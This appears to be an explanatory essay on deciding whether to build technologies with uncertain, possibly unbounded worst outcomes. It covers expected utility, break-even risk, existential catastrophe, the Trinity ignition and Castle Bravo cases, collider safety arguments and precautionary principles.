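# Whether to build a technology whose worst outcomes are uncertain and possibly unbounded

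## What makes this decision different from ordinary cost-benefit analysis?

Some technologies could bring large gains but also do great damage, and for a few of them nobody can confidently say how bad or how likely the damage would be. People have debated nuclear explosives, particle colliders, experiments on dangerous viruses and advanced artificial intelligence in these terms. A society facing such a technology can build it, wait until it knows more or has better protection, or forgo it for good. The choice is partly a problem in decision theory, the study of how to choose when the results are uncertain. It is also a problem in ethics and economics, because the gains and losses may fall on different people, some of them not yet born.

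Governments usually use cost-benefit analysis to decide on roads, medicines and power stations. Analysts list the possible results of each option, put a value on each result, weight the values by their probabilities and compare the totals. This works fairly well when there are accident records and when a mistake can be paid for and corrected. It becomes less reliable when the probabilities are poorly known, when the harm would be permanent, and when the possible loss has no clear upper limit.

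### Expected utility

The usual formal basis for such comparisons is expected utility. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines it, the expected utility of an act is a weighted average. Each possible outcome has a utility, a number for how good or how preferable it is, and its weight is the probability that the act will lead to it:

EU(act) = sum over all outcomes of (probability of the outcome, given the act) × (utility of the outcome)

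Under the theory, one should choose the act with the highest expected utility. In the encyclopedia's example, a walker thinks rain is 60% likely. Carrying an umbrella has a utility of 5 in any weather. Leaving it at home has a utility of 0 in rain and 10 in sunshine, so its expected utility is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, and the walker should take the umbrella. If the three utilities were instead 4, 2 and 8, the outcomes would be ranked in the same order, but leaving the umbrella would have an expected utility of 4.4, against 4 for taking it, so the walker should leave it at home.

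The theory therefore requires the size of the gaps between outcomes as well as their ranking from best to worst, and this requirement is hard to meet for a dangerous technology. Everyone can agree that a disaster would be worse than the present and still disagree about how much worse, and the decision may depend on the size of that difference. The zero point and the unit of the utility scale are arbitrary, because adding the same amount to every utility, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, never changes which act comes out best.

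### A worked example

Suppose that not building a certain technology is worth 100, that building it safely is worth 110, and that disaster is worth 0. These numbers are illustrative and describe no actual technology. If p is the probability of disaster, building has an expected utility of (1 − p) × 110 + p × 0. That equals 100 when

p = 1 − 100/110 = 1/11, or about 9.1%.

This is the break-even risk, the probability of disaster at which building and not building have the same expected utility. Building has the higher expected utility only when the risk is below this level. The break-even risk equals the extra utility from success compared with not building (10), divided by the difference in utility between success and disaster (110).

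| Chance of disaster | Expected utility of building | Expected utility of not building |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 109.9 | 100 |
| 1% | 108.9 | 100 |
| 9.1% | 100 | 100 |
| 20% | 88 | 100 |

If everyone agreed that the chance of disaster was 1%, or that it was 20%, anyone who accepts expected utility and these values would know whether to build. But if competent experts give estimates from 0.1% to 20%, the range straddles the break-even risk, and the calculation gives no answer until the estimates are combined. The midpoint is about 10%, which is just enough to reject building. The geometric mean, a common way to average numbers of very different sizes, is about 1.4%, which is well below break-even and favours building. The definition of expected utility doesn't specify which average to use, or whether to average at all. A decision-maker could also ignore the probabilities and pick the option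 whose worst outcome is least bad, a rule called maximin, and would then refuse to build if there were any chance of disaster above zero.

### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Frank Knight (1921) used "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot. Decision theorists now commonly distinguish three cases, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* describes. Under risk, the decision-maker knows the possible outcomes and can assign probabilities to them. Under uncertainty, the decision-maker knows the outcomes but has no probabilities for them, or only partial and imprecise ones. Under ignorance, the decision-maker does not know all the possible outcomes. A roulette wheel is a case of risk. The worked example, in which experts' estimates range from 0.1% to 20%, is a case of uncertainty.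 It would become a case of ignorance if the technology could also go wrong in ways that none of the experts had imagined.

In practice, the boundaries between categories such as risk and uncertainty are blurred. *The policy landscape and challenges of disaster risk financing* describes a scheme by Stirling, who treats knowledge of outcomes and knowledge of their likelihoods as separate scales, each a matter of degree. He adds that further research sometimes undermines what people thought they knew, so a field can move from apparent risk back towards uncertainty.

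Uncertainty about the odds affects how people choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rival theories, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), describes the best-known demonstration, Daniel Ellsberg's urn. The urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Most people would rather bet on red than on black. Most would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single set of probabilities fits both preferences, because the first implies that black is less likely than red and the second implies that it is more likely. People seem to prefer bets whose odds they know. One response is to call them irrational. Another is to represent what they know as a range of probabilities, from 0 to 2/3 for black, and to look for decision rules that work with ranges.

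Some philosophers think the distinction between risk and uncertainty makes little practical difference. Dominic Roser, whose argument the *Introduction to the Special Issue on Climate Ethics* summarizes, holds that policy-makers almost always have some subjective probability to work with and should use the best one available, even if it is poorly supported. Nick Bostrom reasons similarly in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). For him, the relevant probability is the confidence an ideally reasonable observer would have on present evidence, so an empty cave is unsafe to enter for someone who cannot tell whether a lion lives in it. He also holds that a danger is not negligible just because it is hard to quantify.

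Roser's point is a good argument against ignoring a danger because it lacks a firm number. It helps less with the worked example, where the experts do have probabilities but the decision depends on whose probability one adopts. It also does not deal fully with ignorance, since a probability for "something nobody has thought of" rests on very little. Even so, Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, includes such a category in his list of dangers and thinks it would be foolish to leave it out.

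### Harm that rules out trial and error

Societies have learned to handle most hazards by experiencing them. Engineers, for example, study the wreckage of a bridge or an aircraft and change the design. Bostrom observes in the 2002 paper that this method can't work for a disaster that leaves nobody able to learn from it, and concludes that people must foresee such dangers and pay for prevention. His earliest man-made example is the first atomic test. Physicists had considered since 1942 whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere.

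The same obstacle makes the probability of disaster hard to estimate. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher and the author of *The Precipice*, a book on threats to humanity's future, told the interviewer Andy Fitch that establishing a chance of about one in a hundred might take a thousand trials, with about ten bad results. There is no such record for a catastrophe that can happen only once, so its probability has to be estimated from the best available evidence, with a good deal of inference. Ord calls this evidential probability. Scientists are less used to this kind of reasoning, and Ord concedes that it can also mislead people into too much caution, because institutions that can never allow a single failure may overreach and do lasting damage of another kind.

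Irreversibility also weakens one traditional defence of maximizing expected utility. Some supporters have argued that a person who does this over many gambles will do better in the long run, because the wins and losses average out. But if a gamble can end the series, there may be no later gambles to offset a loss. Other defences survive, including representation theorems, which show that anyone whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions must act as if maximizing expected utility, even in a single choice. However, people who doubt those conditions can no longer rely on the argument that losses will average out.

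A society that waits can usually build later, but one that builds may be unable to go back. As Bostrom (2019) writes in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, "We can invent but we cannot un-invent". In a passage quoted in *Failures to disagree are essential for environmental science to effectively influence policy*, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher conclude that analysts should reduce the expected benefits of any irreversible decision to account for the options it destroys. Waiting can also be irreversible, since people who die before a cure is developed cannot benefit from it later.

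### Large catastrophes and existential ones

Whether humanity could recover from a disaster matters to this decision. In his 2002 paper, Bostrom separates global disasters that humanity could endure from those that would be terminal. He counts a conventional world war as endurable, though horrible, because civilization could eventually recover. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's future potential. His later work on vulnerability sets a much lower threshold for the "devastation" of civilization: the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade. An event could pass that threshold and still leave survivors who rebuild.

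Extinction is only one form of existential catastrophe. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) lists others that worry researchers about as much, such as a war or pandemic that leaves a small population living at subsistence level, with advanced civilization never returning, or a totalitarian regime that uses new technology to control the whole world permanently.

The case for treating these events as a separate class goes back to a comparison by the philosopher Derek Parfit, which Bostrom quotes. Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and one that kills everyone. Most people think the greater difference is between the first two. Parfit thought the difference between the last two was much greater, because only the death of everyone would also prevent the rest of human history.

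Bostrom estimates that about 10^16 human lives of normal length are still to come if the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time. His estimates rise to as many as 10^52 lives if people settle other parts of the universe or if future minds run on computers. This 10^36-fold difference comes entirely from assumptions about technology and about what kinds of mind count.

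In the worked example, disaster was worth 0. If it is worth −L instead, the break-even risk becomes 10/(110 + L), which is 9.1% when L is 0, about 0.9% when L is 1,000, and about 0.001% when L is a million. As L grows without limit, the break-even risk approaches zero, and the choice of L matters more than anything the engineers could find out about the technology.

People disagree about whether L, the size of the worst-case loss, should be so large. Greaves points out that extinction is naturally very bad if the value of a future is the sum of the well-being of everyone who ever lives. This is less clear on person-affecting views, which count only the interests of people who will exist anyway. People who give preventing suffering strong priority over promoting happiness may not think extinction is bad at all, and some people who focus on the harm humans do to other animals may not either.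 The size of the worst case is therefore partly a moral question, so better forecasting would not remove the disagreement.

### The dangers of not building

So far the example has treated not building as a safe 100. But the world without the technology has its own diseases, poverty and hazards, some of which the technology might relieve. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares developing artificial intelligence far more capable than people to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. He rejects the comparison with Russian roulette, because a person who declines to play goes on living as before. His analysis takes a person-affecting view, and in the paper's online version he warns that it leaves out the impersonal perspective and other important factors.

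The comparison depends on two kinds of danger that accumulate differently. Background risk builds up with every year the technology is absent. Asteroids are the standard natural example, and existing nuclear arsenals also count when the decision concerns a later invention. A background risk of 0.1% a year comes to about 1% over a decade and about 9.5% over a century. Transition risk is the one-off danger of introducing the technology, and it depends on how well people manage the introduction. Bostrom earlier called it "step risk", and *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* attributes the term "transition risk" to Ord. Lowering transition risk often requires care, but if that care delays the technology, it can increase the total background risk.

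Suppose that without the technology there is a 5% chance of some other disaster, also worth 0, and that the technology, once safely in place, would remove that risk. Not building is then worth 95 instead of 100, and the break-even risk rises from 9.1% to 13.6%. If the technology would not affect the other disaster, the 5% applies to both options and the break-even risk stays at 9.1%. Background risk is therefore an argument for building only to the extent that the technology would reduce it, and some technologies add to it. Once the first atomic test had passed without igniting the atmosphere, that transition risk was over, but the arsenals that followed created what Bostrom considers a much greater danger, and it has lasted for decades.

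Anyone deciding whether to build therefore needs to know how far to trust a very small estimated probability of disaster, and what to do when the estimates vary too widely to use. They also need to know whether caution can be turned into a consistent rule when inaction is dangerous too, and whether any rule still works when the loss has no upper limit. Much also depends on whether technological development tends towards disaster unless the world changes how it governs itself, how much danger large benefits can justify, and whether faster progress would shorten the dangerous period or make it more dangerous. If waiting looks attractive, they need to know what people would learn in the meantime and whether the delay would last once others had reasons to break it.

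## How far can an estimate of a tiny chance of disaster be trusted?

Physicists have had to work out several times whether an experiment could destroy the world. They concluded each time that the danger was negligible or nonexistent, the experiment went ahead, and the world survived. That record is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because nobody would be left to record a failure. The estimates themselves are also open to doubt, because a calculation that gives a tiny probability may contain a mistake.

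### Atmospheric ignition

The earliest case dates from 1942, when a small group of physicists in Berkeley was discussing atomic weapons. Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* contains the account that Hans Bethe, one of the group, gave him in 1991. Edward Teller asked what an atomic explosion would do to the air. Two nitrogen nuclei can collide and turn into oxygen and carbon, which releases a lot of energy. If that energy made nearby nuclei react too, the burning might spread around the planet. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon head the laboratory at Los Alamos, took the idea seriously enough to go and tell his superior, Arthur Compton. Bethe meanwhile calculated how easily two nitrogen nuclei could penetrate each other and found the reaction "just incredibly unlikely". Emil Konopinski later did more detailed calculations at Los Alamos. In Bethe's view, the matter was settled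 well before the Trinity test, the first atomic explosion, in July 1945.

Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument in a 1946 report, which Los Alamos National Laboratory has since released. They compared how fast nitrogen reactions would produce energy with how fast the hot air would lose it. Most of the loss comes from electrons, whose radiation escapes because air is transparent. A fire could spread only if production exceeded losses. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react, so they deliberately exaggerated the danger by assuming, roughly, that any two nuclei that touched would react. They also checked whether hydrogen in steam from the oceans would increase the danger. Losses still exceeded production at every temperature, although the margin narrowed at the highest ones. They conceded that some more complicated form of burning might sustain itself, and wanted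 further work because of "the complexity of the argument and the absence of satisfactory experimental foundations".

The best-known number in this story has a weak source. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck wrote in a newspaper supplement that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporizing the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reprints the passage along with Bethe's later answer: "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." There are also doubts about Buck's interview with Compton, since many of her quotations repeat his 1956 memoir almost word for word, according to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*. Horgan retells the number as one in three million, which is nine times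 smaller. There is no good evidence that anyone approved the test by comparing a calculated probability with a threshold.

Bethe had earlier been more guarded, and Time quoted him telling the Senate's Atomic Energy Committee that ignition "seems extremely unlikely". Later experience supported his stronger claim. In 1942 physicists expected an atomic bomb to ignite liquid deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, quite easily, but it turned out to be very difficult. Since weapon designers struggled to ignite a fuel they had chosen for the purpose, an accidental reaction in air was unlikely, and Trinity probably carried no real danger of igniting the air. Bostrom nevertheless later used the name Type-0 vulnerability for a hidden danger of this kind, in which people trying out an invention accidentally devastate civilization.

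### Castle Bravo

Nine years after Trinity, designers at Los Alamos badly underestimated the yield of a hydrogen bomb. The United States exploded the bomb, called Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands on March 1, 1954. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, the designers expected 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8, and got 15. The bomb's fuel contained two forms of lithium. The designers counted on lithium-6 to supply tritium, a highly reactive fusion fuel, and treated the more plentiful lithium-7 as essentially inert. But fast neutrons from the fusion reactions also split lithium-7 into helium and tritium, and the extra tritium greatly increased the yield. Measurements of these reactions were poor at the time. *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project* (Bates and Chadwick, 2024) describes one of the first peer-reviewed papers on them, published on the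 day of the test. The 1954 paper's estimate for one route from lithium-7 to tritium was about seven times too low.

The other explosions in the Castle series show how unreliable the forecasts were. Figures are in megatons, with the designers' stated ranges in brackets.

| Test | Forecast before Bravo | Forecast after Bravo | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bravo | 6 (4–8) | – | 15 |
| Romeo | 4 (1.5–7) | 8 (1.5–15) | 11 |
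| Koon | 1 (0.33–2.5) | 1.5 (0.33–4) | 0.11 |
| Union | 3–4 (1–6) | 5–10 (1–18) | 6.9 |
| Yankee | – | 9.5 (7.5–15) | 13.5 |
| Nectar | 1.8 (1–2.5) | 2–3 (1–5) | 1.69 |

Five devices had forecasts from before Bravo, and four of their results fell outside the stated range, three above it and one far below. After Bravo, the designers mostly widened their ranges, and four of the remaining five results fell inside them.

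Eleven days before the Castle Bravo test, the bomb's designers told the scientists running the test that the yield could be about 15 megatons, although they did not expect it to be that large (Kunkle and Ristvet 2013, *Castle Bravo*). The scientists had asked for an upper limit to use in safety planning, so the common story that nobody had imagined such a yield is wrong. Kunkle and Ristvet also argue that the cloud would have been big enough to reach inhabited atolls even at the predicted yield. In their view, the high yield by itself did not cause the fallout there, where about 665 residents received excessive doses of radiation.

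For safety, an upper limit was more useful than a best guess. The ignition report also aimed at a limit by making pessimistic assumptions throughout. However, analysts can make pessimistic assumptions only about quantities they know to be uncertain, so these assumptions don't account for a reaction they have left out altogether.

### The chance that the analysis is flawed

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, express this problem as a formula. A safety report can give only the probability of disaster on the assumption that its own argument is sound. The total probability also includes what might happen if the argument is flawed:

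P(disaster) = P(disaster, if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster, if flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose a report calculates the chance of disaster as one in a billion. The argument looks solid, so a reader puts the chance that it is seriously flawed at one in a thousand. Disaster seems unlikely even if the argument is flawed, so the reader puts the chance of disaster in that case at one in a thousand too. The total chance of disaster is then 0.999 × 10^-9 + 0.001 × 0.001, or just over one in a million. That is about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the argument is flawed.

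The result depends heavily on the risk if the argument is flawed, which is usually the hardest number to estimate. With the other two numbers unchanged, the totals are:

| Risk if the analysis is flawed | Total risk |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | about 2 in a billion |
| 0 | about 1 in a billion |

Such corrections can change the decision whether to build. In the earlier example, if disaster is worth minus 100 million, the break-even risk is about one in ten million. A correction that raises the estimated risk from one in a billion to one in a million therefore changes the better choice from building to not building. When the calculated risk is already 10%, adding one in a million makes no practical difference.

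Ord and colleagues distinguish flaws in an argument's theory, model and calculation. Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because his theory, based on the physics of his day, did not include radioactive heat. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test had an adequate theory, but their model left out an important reaction. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because of a calculation error: one program used imperial units where another expected metric ones. If the theory, model and calculation each have a 99.9% chance of being right, given that the parts before them are right, the argument has about a 0.3% chance of being flawed.

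Evidence about error rates is rough. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all journals were scrutinized as closely as the leading ones. They also cite a sample from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in which about 11% of statistical results contained errors. Most of those were rounding and copying errors, and many would not have changed a conclusion. But a paper can be seriously wrong and never be retracted. One in a thousand is a plausible guess for the error rate of careful analyses, but nobody has measured the rate for arguments about the end of the world.

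### Particle colliders

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which would smash gold nuclei together. *The Black Hole Case* (Johnson, 2009) traces much of the alarm that followed to the physicist Frank Wilczek, who mentioned strangelets while trying to calm fears about black holes. Strangelets are hypothetical lumps of matter containing a type of quark that ordinary matter lacks. If they were stable and negatively charged, one might attract ordinary nuclei and convert them until it had consumed the Earth. Wilczek called this "not plausible", but newspapers reported the possibility.

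Brookhaven commissioned a review, which Wilczek co-wrote. In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues (2000) concluded that well-established physical laws ruled out the proposed disasters and that there was no reason to delay. They based part of their case on cosmic rays. These particles from space, many with more energy than any collider can produce, have been striking the Moon for billions of years without destroying it.

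The comparison isn't exact, because a strangelet made by a cosmic ray would be moving very fast and might pass through the Moon without reacting, while the head-on collisions in a collider could leave slower debris. Dar, De Rújula and colleagues therefore considered strangelets made in open space. Magnetic fields would slow these down, and new stars would then absorb them. From the observed rate of exploding stars, they calculated a risk below two in a billion per year of running RHIC. Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in that argument. If each step had a one-in-ten-thousand chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the calculated risk.

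Assumptions behind reassurances like these sometimes fail. According to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), advances in string theory later undermined Wilczek's reason for thinking that colliders of the time could not make black holes. The question came up again with the more powerful Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva.

Ord and colleagues regard Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano's 2008 analysis of the LHC as a good model for such work. Giddings and Mangano argued that small black holes should quickly evaporate. If they did not, they should keep an electric charge, so cosmic rays would already have produced black holes that got stuck inside the Earth or other bodies. If they were both stable and neutral, they would either grow too slowly to matter or have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see.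 Each argument is there in case the previous one fails. If three such arguments were independent and each had a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that all three were wrong would be one in a million. These arguments share some physics, so the real protection is smaller.

Their paper gave no probability, but Mangano mentioned one in a talk at Oxford. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports his figure as less than 10^-40. We can learn very little about the total risk from a number that small, because an error somewhere in the reasoning is far more likely.

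Critics also asked how small a risk must be to be acceptable. Kent (2004), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, argued that the reviewers of RHIC had accepted too high a risk and had underestimated how bad extinction would be. The Moon's survival can rule out a large risk without ruling out a small one. If it limits the risk to two in a billion per year, the limit over the ten years RHIC was meant to run is two in a hundred million. With 6.5 billion people alive, that allows up to 130 expected deaths, before counting future generations. This figure is an upper limit, not a forecast, but regulators would not normally ignore it.

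Ord and colleagues applied similar arithmetic to the LHC. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths, and the safety argument had only a one-in-ten-thousand chance of being flawed, the risk of disaster if it was flawed would have to be below 0.15%. They thought no one had yet justified such a low figure and wanted further analysis by people from several fields. *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* proposes a related check, in which one team argues for safety and another looks for flaws. Physicists usually dismiss an idea with a 1% chance of being right, which saves time in ordinary research but is dangerous when even a one-in-a-million chance of error matters.

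### Evidence from survivors

Suppose that natural collisions destroy a typical planet every few million years in one universe and never do so in another. Observers in both universes will find that their own planet has survived, since otherwise they would not be there to look. They therefore cannot work out which universe they live in from their planet's survival alone.

Five years after the RHIC particle collider began running, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) pointed out in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* that many earlier safety bounds were biased because observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. They based their own bound on when the Earth formed rather than on its survival. If planet-destroying catastrophes were frequent, few planets would last long, so most observers would live early in cosmic history, on the first planets to form. The Earth formed relatively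 late. Using this and the estimated ages of other planets, they calculated with 99.9% confidence that such catastrophes strike a planet at most once in a billion years on average.

The bound covers catastrophes that come from outside and end all life on a planet, such as a spontaneous collapse of the vacuum of space into a lower-energy state. It does not cover disasters with survivors or those a civilization causes itself, such as nuclear war or engineered diseases. The bound does not apply directly to colliders, so Tegmark and Bostrom used the work of Jaffe and colleagues to argue that collider risk was less than a thousandth of the natural risk, and therefore below 10^-12 per year.

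Both that step and the original bound are disputed. *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* argues that the inference from the Earth's age requires an assumption about how catastrophes occur, which most of the proposed mechanisms do not satisfy. On conservative assumptions, the work on RHIC supports a ratio of only one tenth, which would raise the collider limit to 10^-10 per year. The paper adds that accepting even a 10^-12 risk of destroying the Earth would be far out of line with normal policy on radiation.

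### Does error make every conjecture a threat?

An analysis can overstate a danger as well as understate it. The Koon nuclear device, for example, produced about a tenth of its predicted yield. Ord and colleagues accept that errors can go either way for risks of ordinary size. However, correcting an error can hardly lower a calculated risk of one in a billion in absolute terms but could raise it a great deal, so allowing for error usually increases the total estimated risk.

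How much the estimate increases depends on how likely disaster is if the analysis is flawed, and sceptics have a stronger case on this point. A faulty proof of safety is not evidence of danger. If Bethe had made a mistake in 1942, the air still would not have burned. Independent evidence, such as the difficulty of igniting deuterium, lowers the risk that remains if the analysis is wrong, and can make the correction very small.

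Ord and colleagues also consider the objection that their argument would forbid everything, even dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that this will not end the world. They answer that there is no plausible way it could, and that not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to cause disaster, so the two possibilities cancel out. This answer works for pencils, but somebody still has to decide which mechanisms are plausible enough to count. Attempts to write precaution into a rule face the same problem.

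This argument might also be flawed. But even if there is a 90% chance that it is wrong and the report's estimate of one in a billion should be taken at face value, the combined estimate is about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's figure.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) discusses an objection known as Pascal's mugging, in which anyone could block a project by claiming it has a tiny chance of doing enormous harm. The paper argues that the claimed probabilities of disaster from artificial intelligence are far from tiny. When an estimate is several per cent, a mistake in the analysis could have made it too low as easily as too high.

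## What do precautionary principles tell a decision-maker to do?

The physicists who reviewed colliders had no agreed rule for acting on a danger they could neither confirm nor completely rule out. Environmental law has had such rules since the 1980s, known as the precautionary principle. The mildest of its many versions only bar officials from using scientific doubt as an excuse for doing nothing, while the strictest would ban an activity because it might conceivably do irreversible harm. A government could therefore follow one version and still approve a technology that another would forbid.

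### The main texts

The best-known version is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Under this principle, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible environmental damage may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to delay cost-effective action against it. A minister can still put off a measure for other reasons, such as that it costs too much for what it would achieve.

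Daniel Steel reports in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* that critics call the principle that precautions don't require complete certainty true but trivial, because no reasonable person thinks they do. But decision-makers have sometimes come close to insisting on certainty. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of asbestos. For a long time people disregarded the danger because nobody had proved that asbestos caused lung disease, and when the proof came, it was often too late to prevent severe damage.

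In January 1998, the Science and Environmental Health Network convened 32 scientists, lawyers, activists and others at Wingspread, the Johnson Foundation's headquarters, where they agreed on a more demanding statement. The network's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998) reprints it. Under the statement, people should take precautionary measures when an activity threatens health or the environment, even if science has not fully established some of the causes and effects. The harm does not have to be serious or irreversible, and the text does not mention cost-effectiveness. The proponent of the activity bears the burden of proof. The decision must involve the people who might be affected and consider every alternative, including no action. The participants objected that risk assessment and cost-benefit analysis give new products the benefit of the doubt and leave victims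 to prove what harmed them.

The European Union wrote the principle into its founding treaty in 1992, for environmental policy, without defining it. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) explains when and how to use it. According to a press release from the European Commission (2000), measures should be proportionate to the chosen level of protection, consistent with similar measures and open to review as new data arrive. Officials should also examine the benefits and costs of acting and of not acting. The principle covers human, animal and plant health as well as the environment. EUR-Lex's official summary, *The precautionary principle*, mentions stopping the distribution of a product or ordering its withdrawal as possible uses.

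European courts have given the principle more force than this list might suggest. The 2002 *Artegodan* ruling requires authorities to put the protection of health, safety and the environment before economic interests, as *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes. In 2018 the EU's General Court used the same wording when it upheld restrictions on several pesticides. But the stricter side does not always win. The prosecution of activists in France who had damaged cans of glyphosate weedkiller raised the question of whether the EU's procedure for approving pesticides was cautious enough. The Court of Justice of the European Union found the rules valid (*There are no grounds to question the validity of the regulation*, 2019).

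### Weak and strong versions

Philosophers often sort these texts into weak and strong versions. According to *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change* (Buchak 2019), the weak version holds that lack of certainty is not a reason to refrain from precautions, and the strong version holds that it is a reason to take them. Rio is weak in this sense and Wingspread is strong.

Nearly all the versions share three parts, which allow a finer comparison: a harm condition (how bad the possible damage must be), a knowledge condition (how good the evidence must be) and a remedy (what people should do if both conditions hold). Steel treats all three as adjustable and offers two sample versions, one that would replace an activity where feasible and one that would ban it. *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (2017) quotes another version, written for catastrophes.

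| Version | Harm condition | Knowledge condition | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio | Serious or irreversible environmental damage | A threat, without full scientific certainty | Do not postpone cost-effective measures because of the uncertainty |
| Wingspread | Any harm to health or the environment | A threat, with some causes and effects not fully established | Take precautionary measures; the proponent bears the burden of proof |
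| Steel's milder sample | Irreversible harm | Some scientific evidence | Substitute an alternative if feasible |
| Catastrophe version | Catastrophe | A scientifically plausible mechanism | Phase out or significantly restrict |
| Steel's harsher sample | Irreversible harm | Mere possibility | Ban |

A precautionary principle is stronger if it applies to smaller harms or on weaker evidence, or if it requires a more drastic remedy. The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider shows how much the evidence requirement matters. Steel's stricter sample principle would have kept the collider off because a runaway strangelet was conceivable, while his milder one would have let it run because nobody had evidence that it would do any damage. Under the catastrophe version, the decision would have depended on whether the physicist Frank Wilczek was right to call the strangelet mechanism "not plausible".

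Some versions of the principle can't be ranked against each other by strength. The catastrophe version, for example, applies to far fewer activities than the Wingspread version but is stricter about those it covers. *There is no core to precaution* goes further, arguing that precaution is many separate things and that ranking them by strength makes little sense. It bases this argument on the practices of navigators, who take different precautions at different stages of a voyage.

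The conditions can also depend on each other. The Internet Encyclopedia describes a scheme by Alan Randall in which evidence stronger than E of a threat more serious than T calls for a remedy more potent than R. A regulator might demand good evidence before restricting something that causes rashes, but accept much weaker evidence before restricting something that could start a pandemic. Randall would also accept weaker evidence for remedies likely to reveal more about the danger, a reason for caution related to the value of waiting.

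Even the choice of remedy can be unclear. Research into solar geoengineering, which would cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight, might be seen as a precaution. Davies and Vinders find in *Geoengineering, the Precautionary Principle, and the Search For Climate Safety* that people also invoke the precautionary principle against this research, because of its possible political effects.

### Choosing an action, judging evidence and setting procedure

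The texts leave open what kind of rule a precautionary principle is. Suppose a factory wants to use a new solvent, and animal studies suggest that it can cause permanent nerve damage. If an older solvent does the same job, an official who follows Steel's milder sample principle should tell the factory to keep using the older one. Here the principle is used to choose an action. David Resnik's principle, which is of the same kind, recommends reasonable measures against plausible and serious threats. It leaves more to judgement, since people have to decide what is reasonable.

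A principle can instead set standards of evidence. Scientists normally try hard to avoid false positives, claims of an effect that does not exist, because later research builds on them. Regulators may have more reason to fear false negatives, in which they pass a harmful substance as safe. Toxicologists allow for this with a safety margin, dividing a dose that appeared acceptable in animals, usually by 100, because people may be more sensitive. If the animals tolerated 50 milligrams of the solvent per kilogram of body weight a day, the limit for people would be 0.5 milligrams per kilogram.

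John Harris and Søren Holm object that giving more weight to evidence of harm than to evidence of safety distorts what people believe, and so does more harm than good in the long run. This is a fair criticism of a principle about belief, but it has less force against the toxicologists' margin. Toxicologists can divide by 100 without believing that people are exactly 100 times as sensitive as rats, because the margin is an assumption to act on until better evidence is available.

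A precautionary principle can set the procedure for reaching a decision, and the best-known way is to assign the burden of proof. In the earlier worked example, the break-even risk was 9.1% and experts' estimates ran from 0.1% to 20%. With the same evidence and values, the burden of proof alone decides whether the project goes ahead. If opponents have to show that the risk is above 9.1%, they will fail, because respectable experts put it much lower, and the project will go ahead. If the builders have to show that the risk is below 9.1%, they will also fail, because other experts put it as high as 20%, and the project will not go ahead.

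The result also depends on the standard of proof, so assigning the burden of proof without stating a standard settles very little. SEHN writes that those responsible for an activity "must vouch for its harmlessness", and critics reply that nobody can prove anything completely safe. Most supporters have in mind a lower standard, which requires builders to show that the activity is safe up to some threshold. Builders would meet the standard if it required only one competent expert who put the risk below 9.1%.

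European law reverses the burden of proof for only some products. According to EMFs.info's *Extracts from the Summary of the EU Communication on the precautionary principle*, some countries require approval before firms can sell types of products deemed dangerous in advance, and treat these products as dangerous until businesses do the scientific work to show that they are safe. For other products, users or public authorities may have to demonstrate the danger. Officials can shift the burden to a producer in a particular case, but not as a general rule. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2015) reports that most experts agree the principle does not itself call for bans or a reversed burden of proof.

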